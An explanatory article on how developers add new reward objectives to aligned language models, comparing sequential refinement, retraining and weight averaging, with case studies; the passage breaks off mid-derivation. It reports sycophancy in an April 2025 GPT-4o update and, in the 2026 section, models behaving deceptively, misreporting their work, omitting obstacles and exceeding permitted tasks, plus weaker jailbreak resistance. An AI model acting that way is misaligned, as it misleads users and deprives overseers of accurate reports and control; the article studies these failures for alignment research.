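# Adding new reward objectives to an aligned model: sequential refinement, retraining from scratch and weight combination

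## Three ways to add a criterion to an aligned model

After pre-training, a language model can continue text. Its developers then align it, which means training it further so that its replies meet criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They usually have to add criteria later, because they find a failure in use, a regulator issues a rule, or people start using the model for something nobody had tested. Training for a new criterion changes the same weights that produce the old behaviour, so it can weaken that behaviour.

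In October 2025, OpenAI added criteria for sensitive conversations to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company consulted more than 170 clinicians and wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies for users who show signs of psychosis or mania, or who become attached to the model at the expense of the people around them (OpenAI calls this emotional reliance). It then trained the existing model further. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% for the August version to 97%. An addendum to the model's system card also lists scores for older criteria. Several rose, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, which may be noise. OpenAI describes the training step only as post-training, a term that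 covers several different procedures.

### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

To train a model towards a criterion, developers first have to express it in a form that an algorithm can use, usually comparisons between responses. A rater sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks one. The prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ make up a preference pair. For emotional reliance, $x$ might be a user's remark that talking to the model is better than talking to people, $y_w$ a warm reply that also affirms the value of the people in the user's life, and $y_l$ a reply that simply welcomes the attachment.

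A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. It is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

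A difference of zero gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became a comparison.

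Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$; the literature calls $\pi_\theta$ the policy. RLHF looks for the weights that solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

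Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them and over the model's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the trained model $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models' response distributions match and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

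Training penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model because the reward model learned from the responses of one particular model, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither purpose involves protecting older objectives, but the penalty can still do so, depending on which model serves as the reference.

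Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The RLHF problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy, in other words, is the reference model with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model makes the unknown term cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that contains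 only probabilities the two models can supply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step makes $y_w$ more probable and $y_l$ less probable, with most weight on the pairs that the current model still ranks incorrectly. The average is over a fixed dataset of pairs, so the developer doesn't need new responses during training.

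### Several rewards at once

$N$ objectives give $N$ rewards, $r_1$ to $r_N$, and the same response can score high on one and low on another. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this conflict in requests for potentially harmful help. They told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

The commonest way to train on several rewards is to add them up into a scalarised reward,

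$$R_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

and to use $R_w$ wherever a single reward would go. The weights $w_i$ fix the exchange rate between objectives before training begins. Because they sum to one, a new reward takes its share from the others. Something of this kind happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update brought in a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more flattering, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the early diagnosis is that this signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

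No choice of weights is correct in itself, so researchers compare methods by the full range of trade-offs they offer. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Suppose model A scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, model B scores 0.7 on both, and model C scores 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness. A and B are both on the front, and a developer could reasonably want either. Both dominate C, so there is no reason to choose it. The true front is unknown for real systems, so "Pareto-optimal" in an experimental paper means that no other model reached in that experiment dominated the one described.

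### What counts as forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks caused by updates that help the current one. The term comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a sequence of tasks, each with its own data and loss. The goal is to keep the total loss over all tasks low, even though data from earlier tasks are unavailable or only partly available while the model trains on the current one. A model held too firmly to its old behaviour to prevent forgetting cannot learn the new task.

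Let $S_i(\theta)$ be a model's score on objective $i$, measured on prompts kept out of training. If a round of training takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then $S_i(\theta) - S_i(\theta')$ measures how far the score on objective $i$ fell. A positive difference is forgetting, and a negative one is positive transfer, an improvement on an old objective that the round did not train for. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) calls forgetting partial rather than catastrophic as long as the score on the earlier objective stays above that of the base model, before any of the preference training under study. That is a lenient standard for safety-critical systems, where losing half of a gain may already be unacceptable.

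A lower score on the old criterion can also be the intended result. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) distinguishes alignment from ordinary fine-tuning because alignment's target changes with norms and regulations. If a new rule requires the model to refuse a type of request that the old reward model scored highly for answering, the old score on those requests has to fall. Only drops on prompts where the old criterion still applies should count as forgetting.

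### The three routes in one notation

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting checkpoint: the weights after the model has learned to follow instructions from example answers, and before any of the preference training in question. Let $\theta_1$ be the aligned model, which the developer obtained by training from $\theta_0$ on $r_1$ (itself possibly a weighted sum from earlier rounds), and let $r_2$ be the new reward. Write $\mathrm{Train}(\theta;\, r,\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the weights that result from starting at $\theta$ and training on reward $r$ with reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, by RLHF or by DPO on the corresponding pairs. The policies of $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$. The three routes are then

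$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sequential refinement:} \quad & \theta_{\mathrm{seq}} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_1;\; r_2,\; \pi_1)\\
\text{retraining from scratch:} \quad & \theta_{\mathrm{joint}} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_0;\; w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2,\; \pi_0)\\
\text{weight combination:} \quad & \theta_{\mathrm{comb}} = \lambda_1 \theta_1 + \lambda_2 \theta_2, \quad \theta_2 = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_0;\; r_2,\; \pi_0)
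\end{aligned}$$

Sequential refinement is the least work. Bhandari and colleagues, who study it with DPO, start each stage from the weights that the previous stage produced, and those weights also become the new reference model. (For evaluation they go back to the original base model as the reference, since scores taken against a moving reference would not be comparable between stages.) The old reward appears nowhere in the new training signal, so it may seem that nothing holds the old behaviour in place. The exact solution of the RLHF problem gives a more interesting answer. If the first round reaches its optimum, $\pi_1$ is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}$. Taking $\pi_1$ as the reference for a second round with the same $\beta$ gives

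$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

which is the policy that a single round on $r_1 + r_2$ would have reached from $\pi_0$. The old reward still counts in full, and the order of the two rounds makes no difference. The score on the old objective can fall all the same if the two rewards conflict. In the extreme case where $r_2 = -r_1$, the second round undoes the first and leads back to $\pi_0$. If the developer instead starts from $\theta_1$ but keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r_2/\beta}$, and $r_1$ has disappeared altogether. In this idealised picture the memory of the old objective sits entirely in the reference model; the starting weights contribute nothing.

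Unlike the ideal case, real training stops early and uses a finite set of prompts, mostly chosen for the new objective. The training loss does not constrain behaviour on prompts outside this set, and because all prompts share the same weights, that behaviour can shift as a side effect. Sequential refinement with a moving reference can therefore cause forgetting even when the two rewards are compatible. Any performance lost to a conflict between the rewards would also be lost in a single round on $r_1 + r_2$, which has the same optimum.

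In retraining from scratch, the developer goes back to $\theta_0$ and trains on the old and new objectives together instead of in sequence. "From scratch" here means from the shared pre-trained checkpoint. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase in its other machine learning sense, starting from random weights. DPO has no explicit reward to sum, so the developer pools the preference pairs or adds up the losses, and each objective's share of the mixture acts roughly like $w_i$.

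A model retrained from scratch has no earlier stage to forget, but it can still be worse than its predecessor on an old criterion. The weight $w_1$ on the old reward may be too small, or the two rewards may conflict. An old correction may also be missing from the data the developer kept, so the retrained model never learns it. Users who compare the two releases see the same decline whatever the cause.

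Weight combination trains a separate specialist for the new reward and then averages parameters. In the version Rame and colleagues call a rewarded soup, one model is trained per reward, all from the same starting checkpoint, and their weights are averaged using non-negative coefficients $\lambda_i$ that sum to one. The $\lambda_i$ resemble the $w_i$ of the scalarised reward, but the developer sets them after training, by trying several mixtures on validation prompts and keeping the best. Because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, the average of two models is not guaranteed to behave like a compromise between them. Rame and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis that it does, and tie this to the shared pre-trained start, which keeps the models close together. In an appendix, they also claim that the method suits iterative alignment because it can take in new opinions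 while preventing the forgetting of old behaviour. Related methods mix the outputs of several models or distil them into one.

Adapters reduce the resources that all three routes need. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times q$ and $A$ is $q \times k$, with the rank $q$ far smaller than either dimension. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the frozen model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards recovers $W_0$. By adapting only two kinds of attention matrix in this way, Hu and colleagues cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer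 who uses adapters can therefore store a specialist for every objective and every past round. Combining these specialists means averaging the products $B_iA_i$, because averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately gives a different model.

| Route | What the developer must keep | Training runs to add one objective | Where old behaviour can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential refinement | The current aligned weights, which also serve as the reference model | One, on the new objective only | During the new run, which has no old data or old reward in it |
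| Retraining from scratch | The shared checkpoint, and the old preference pairs or the old reward models with their prompts | One on all objectives for each choice of $w_i$ | In the weighting, in conflicts between rewards, and in anything the kept data fail to record |
| Weight combination | The shared checkpoint and the trained model for each earlier reward | One, on the new objective only, and then tests of several $\lambda_i$ | In the averaging, which reduces the share of the old specialist |

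The old reward models or test sets are worth keeping with all three methods, because without them a developer cannot measure $S_i$ or tell whether the model has lost performance on the old objectives. Weight combination also needs them for choosing $\lambda_i$, because the developer has to score each mixture on both the old and new objectives.

How much training each method takes depends on whether the developer already knows the trade-off they want. Rame and colleagues count $N$ runs for a soup of $N$ rewards and $M$ runs for scalarised training with $M$ different weightings, where $M$ has to be large to map the whole front. Retraining for a single weighting settled in advance takes one run, but that run gets longer with each added objective. If every objective brings the same amount of data and the developer retrains each time one arrives, reaching five objectives means processing $1+2+3+4+5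 = 15$ portions of data, compared with five for sequential refinement or weight combination.

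## How developers repeat alignment over successive releases

Retraining takes more work with every added objective, and developers keep adding objectives to models in public use. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025 that changed the model's personality and helpfulness.

In a typical round, users report a failure, such as the model inventing court rulings when asked about the law. The developer collects prompts that cause the failure and writes down what a good reply would contain. The current model answers each prompt several times, and raters compare the answers. The developer can train a separate reward model on these comparisons, or add them to the old ones and retrain the existing reward model on everything. The developer then carries out the training run, runs release tests, and often tries the new version with a small share of users. After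 release, people use it in ways the tests did not cover and find another failure, which starts the next round.

Release tests have to include the old objectives. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one and accepts any drop smaller than one point, the model can lose almost ten points over ten releases without failing a test. Hou and colleagues conclude from several studies of forgetting that developers should measure it over the whole post-training pipeline rather than at any single fine-tuning step. For successive releases, that would mean keeping the old test sets fixed and comparing every new version with the best earlier one.

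Each round also involves two checkpoints that are easy to confuse. One writes the responses that raters compare. This should be the latest model, because its text is what the reward model will have to score. The other is the checkpoint from which training starts, and here the developer has a real choice. After $k$ rounds, the two simplest options are

$$\theta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_k;\; r_{k+1},\; \pi_k) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}\Big(\theta_0;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} w_i r_i,\; \pi_0\Big)$$

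Starting from $\theta_k$ carries over everything in the weights, including good behaviour that nobody wrote down and faults that nobody has noticed, while starting from $\theta_0$ carries over only what the developer kept as data or rewards. A developer can also go back further than $\theta_0$, to the base model (the pre-trained model before training on example answers), or pre-train a new one.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

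While developing its early assistant, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies on a roughly weekly cycle. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this iterated online RLHF. Crowdworkers talked to the best policy available and chose between pairs of its responses. The team added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on the combined set, and used them to train new policies for the crowdworkers to test. The main aim was to improve the reward models. Early comparison data contain few very good responses, so a reward model trained on them ranks good responses inaccurately. This is a problem because a well-trained policy produces mostly good responses.

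Bai and colleagues trained a new model in each iteration of their "online" training and carried the pool of comparisons over from week to week. They point out that this differs from what "online" suggests, a single model that keeps learning. Keeping the earlier comparisons mattered especially for harmlessness, because the online phase lasted about five weeks and produced some 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. The harmlessness data came from earlier collection, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful replies. If the team had continued training its last policy on the new comparisons alone, those rounds would have contained no harmlessness data.

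Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresh data helped beyond making the dataset larger. They trained one model on comparisons from the earliest collection and another on an equal number drawn from all the stages, and crowdworkers preferred the second. Both models started from the same checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuing from the previous policy would have done worse.

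*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, labelled V1 to V5. Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected comparisons of responses from the latest version, for much the same reason as Anthropic. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Up to V4, the team trained the policy by rejection sampling: it generated several answers to each prompt with the most recent model, selected one using the best available reward model, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. After that, it added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the rejection sampling checkpoint.

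In the earlier rounds, the training answers came only from the version immediately before, so V3 learned from samples of V2. The models kept improving overall, but V3 had more trouble than its predecessors writing rhyming verse. The team then used replay, mixing earlier data into later training, by adding the best samples from all previous versions. It reports that this dealt with the problem. The evidence is slight, because the researchers noticed the loss by reading outputs and give no figures for the improvement. Still, this is an early public record of forgetting between versions of a major chat model, and it involved a skill that neither reward model had been built to track.

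### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The loop failed more publicly at OpenAI, whose post-mortem of 2 May 2025 describes one round in unusual detail. The company had several candidate improvements for GPT-4o, including better use of user feedback, memory (what the model retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. It often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one updated model. The user-feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

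OpenAI had reason to train on user ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward replies that agree with them. The updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Memory may have made this sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the reward based on user ratings contributed.

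The release process had several chances to catch the fault:

| Check before release | What it found | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good results, including on behaviour | None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | The testers did not have sycophancy on their list, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
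| Safety evaluations | The candidate passed | The tests with power to block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |

The last check was a trial that could not independently test the new reward. In these trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on the first of these measures whether or not it has become more sycophantic. OpenAI gave the trial's result more weight than the testers' unease, and later described the decision to launch as the wrong call. It was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, two closely related problems, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

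The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback restores the old behaviour completely because it brings back the old weights, but it also removes any improvements the update made. It is only possible if the developer has kept the earlier model ready to serve.

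Most of OpenAI's later changes concerned testing and release decisions. It began adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process and said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The company said little about changes to training. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions refining core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

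OpenAI does not say in the post-mortem whether the April update went through the full post-training sequence or continued from a GPT-4o that it had already aligned. It does say that each update "involves new post-training", and it describes post-training as taking a pre-trained base model, fine-tuning it on ideal responses and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Taken literally, these two remarks together would mean that OpenAI repeats the whole of alignment from the base model for every update, which would be a form of retraining from scratch, but the second remark describes post-training in general. OpenAI describes combining adjustments to the training process and does not mention averaging weights.

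If OpenAI restarted from the base model, the new version never acquired enough resistance to sycophancy. If OpenAI continued training an aligned version, the model lost some of the resistance it had, and replaying old data would help mainly in that case.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the disclosures of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at complex tasks without human help, but internal tests found that it had become worse in other respects. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain,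 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Persistence can conflict with obedience to limits, because a more persistent model is more likely to find a way round any obstacle to its task, including a permission it doesn't have. The decline may therefore reflect a conflict between objectives more than forgetting, though Jain describes a trade-off without saying what in training caused it. This time, testing found the faults and OpenAI held the model back because of them. They included deception, which OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat as a reason to block a launch.

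*OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal story in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says that OpenAI plans to use the same base model to create future GPT-6 models. If "base model" has the meaning it had in OpenAI's 2025 post-mortem, the company plans to keep the expensive pre-training and redo the alignment, which would remove any faults introduced in post-training but not those from pre-training. But journalists also use the term loosely, and it could mean GPT-6.1 Astra itself, in which case the next model would be Astra with further training, an example of sequential refinement.

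OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving the model's predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the system card's safety summary, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Honest reporting was also one of GPT-6.1 Astra's weak points, though the two findings may come from different tests, and the resemblance does not prove that the models share a base. OpenAI also found that both 6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response, so testing and correction can take place within a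 single release.

OpenAI disclosed more about which stages of training it changed for GPT-6 Astra, the model before these two. The model's safety overview says that the alignment improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses in reinforcement learning. Changing pre-training data requires repeating at least some pre-training, so this update probably went back to an earlier stage than any of the three routes requires. OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. Such tests let a developer check a new model for old failures even when it doesn't reuse the previous model's weights.

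Beyond such remarks, developers of the leading commercial models have disclosed little about where they restart training for each release, so outsiders usually can't tell why a new release scores lower. Some technical reports give more detail about the stages within a single release. Cohere's report on Command A describes merging specialist models, and the reports on Z.ai's GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 describe distilling earlier checkpoints into later ones.

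## What later training does to earlier objectives, and why

Anyone can train an open model for one objective, measure it, train for a second, and measure the first again, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial release. Bhandari and colleagues did this with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. They updated only LoRA adapters, which have about 1% as many parameters as the model, and made one pass over each dataset. They ran each pair of objectives in both orders.

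The objectives came from four public datasets. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected for its early assistant, supplied helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 9,000 training pairs each. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets share under 1% of their prompts, and no pair of responses has opposite labels in the two sets. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two criteria, but many of its harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, so the training signal is much stronger. HelpSteer2 supplied verbosity and coherence (about 2,000 pairs each), and UltraFeedback supplied instruction following and honesty (7,000 each).

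The main measure is a margin on held-out pairs. With $\pi_0$ for the policy of the untouched Llama model, the margin of a pair is

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

The first measure, the margin, is positive if training has widened the model's preference for the better response. The second, which the researchers call relative preference accuracy, is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The untouched model scores 0 on the first and 50% on the second by construction. An accuracy of 60% therefore means that training widened the preference for the better response in 60% of the pairs, not that the model ranks 60% of them correctly.

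In HH-RLHF, helpfulness training produced an average margin of 0.731. With $\beta$ at 0.3, this means the odds of the better response over the worse had grown about elevenfold (as a geometric average). Harmlessness training then cut the margin to 0.228, leaving about a twofold increase in the odds, and reduced accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4%. When the order was reversed, harmlessness declined less after helpfulness training. In UltraFeedback, however, the second round improved both objectives in either order.

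The table gives the results for all eight orderings. The fourth column shows how training for the new objective changed the old margin of a model that had never been trained for the old objective. It comes from the runs in which the new objective went first. The fifth column is the sum of the third and fourth.

| Dataset | Old → new objective | Old margin after its own training | Effect of the new training alone | Sum | Old margin measured after both | Old accuracy before → after the new training |
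|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.622 | +0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
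| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 14.071 | +1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following → honesty | 8.195 | +6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instruction following | 5.331 | +7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

The sums come fairly close to the measured margins in most rows. The clearest exception is coherence, which verbosity training barely changed on its own but lowered by 0.205 when it came second. In the other seven rows, the sums give the right direction of change. The ideal solution of the RLHF problem predicts this general pattern, since the contributions of the two rounds add when the reference moves. The pattern also suggests that "forgetting" is too dramatic a word for most of the losses. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, for example, lowered the helpfulness margin by about half a point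 whether or not the model had trained for helpfulness first.

The effect of later training on an earlier objective is hard to predict from the objectives' names. Helpfulness training weakened harmlessness on HH-RLHF but strengthened it on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the preferred helpful answers are mostly benign. Developers have to look at the preference pairs to tell whether a new objective is likely to weaken an old one.

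The study has no joint-training arm, so it cannot show how much of each loss a developer could have avoided by training on both objectives together. Joint training might have done much better in HH-RLHF, where the prompts hardly overlap and a model could in principle learn a different behavior for each kind of prompt. The study also has no merging arm, so its results are not direct evidence about rewarded soups. With 1,000 test pairs, a fall of 10.7 points is far too large to come from the choice of pairs, but the study used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the fall would vary if the training were repeated.

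### Averages and single examples

The table shows that when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin almost doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230, but accuracy dropped by almost ten points. This can happen because the margin is averaged over all pairs, while accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Suppose four pairs have margins of 1, 1, 1 and −1 before the new training, and 6, 2, −1 and −2 after it. The average rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Harmlessness training changes margins a lot in this dataset, so a likely cause is that pairs in which the more helpful answer was also the safer one gained enough to outweigh losses on other pairs. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence, and for a developer it probably is, since a very large margin on one prompt does not help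 a user who gets a worse answer to another.

A third measure, used to follow single pairs, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. In HelpSteer2, both the margin and the accuracy for verbosity had fallen after coherence training, but this per-token preference had risen in 60.9% of the verbosity pairs. The comparison with the untouched model cancels out when one stage is subtracted from the next, so the changes in the margin and the per-token preference can differ only because the two measures treat length differently. Pairs that illustrate verbosity naturally differ in length.

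The changes varied with the strength of each pair's per-token preference after the first round. In HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the strongest preferences lost 0.093 under harmlessness training, while the weakest quarter lost nothing. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since pairs picked for an unusually high score tend to score lower next time. Regression to the mean cannot explain the UltraFeedback results, where the strongest quarter gained most (0.805 in one order and 1.027 in the other). All three measures score responses already in the dataset, so they do not show how good the model's own replies are after training, which is what its users would notice.

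*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) also counts individual examples for knowledge questions. A question that the model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards (1→0) counts as forgetting, and a change from incorrect to correct (0→1) counts as backward transfer, the paper's term for positive transfer. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after training may still have lost ten answers and gained ten others. These counts need a correction for luck, because on four-option questions where a model guesses both times, about 19% will go from right to wrong without any loss of knowledge.

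By this measure, the damage was milder than the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after supervised or reinforcement training of base models, along with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Their results were less clear for models that had already learned to follow instructions, which are closer to the situation of a developer adding an objective. With little training data, forgetting and transfer were both small. With more data the effects were mixed, and the researchers ask for better-controlled studies. They also report that model merging does not reliably reduce forgetting, which is evidence against any general claim that averaging weights prevents it, although Rame and colleagues were writing about rewards and Harmon and colleagues measured knowledge from pre-training.

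### When a new reward lowers an old one

The effect of one objective on another is simple to describe mathematically if the training step is small. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider a step that raises some score $s(x,y)$ while a KL penalty holds the model near its current policy. As in the exact solution behind DPO, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If $\eta$ is small, the probability $p(y)$ of a response $y$ changes by about $\eta\, p(y)\,(s(y)-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score over the model's own responses, so responses that score above average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely.

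Multiplying each gain by an old reward $r_{\mathrm{old}}(y)$ and adding up gives the change in the average old reward:

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{old}}] = \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y}\big(r_{\mathrm{old}}(x,y),\, s(x,y)\big)\Big] + O(\eta^2)$$

The covariance is the average of the product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if responses that score well on one tend to score well on the other.

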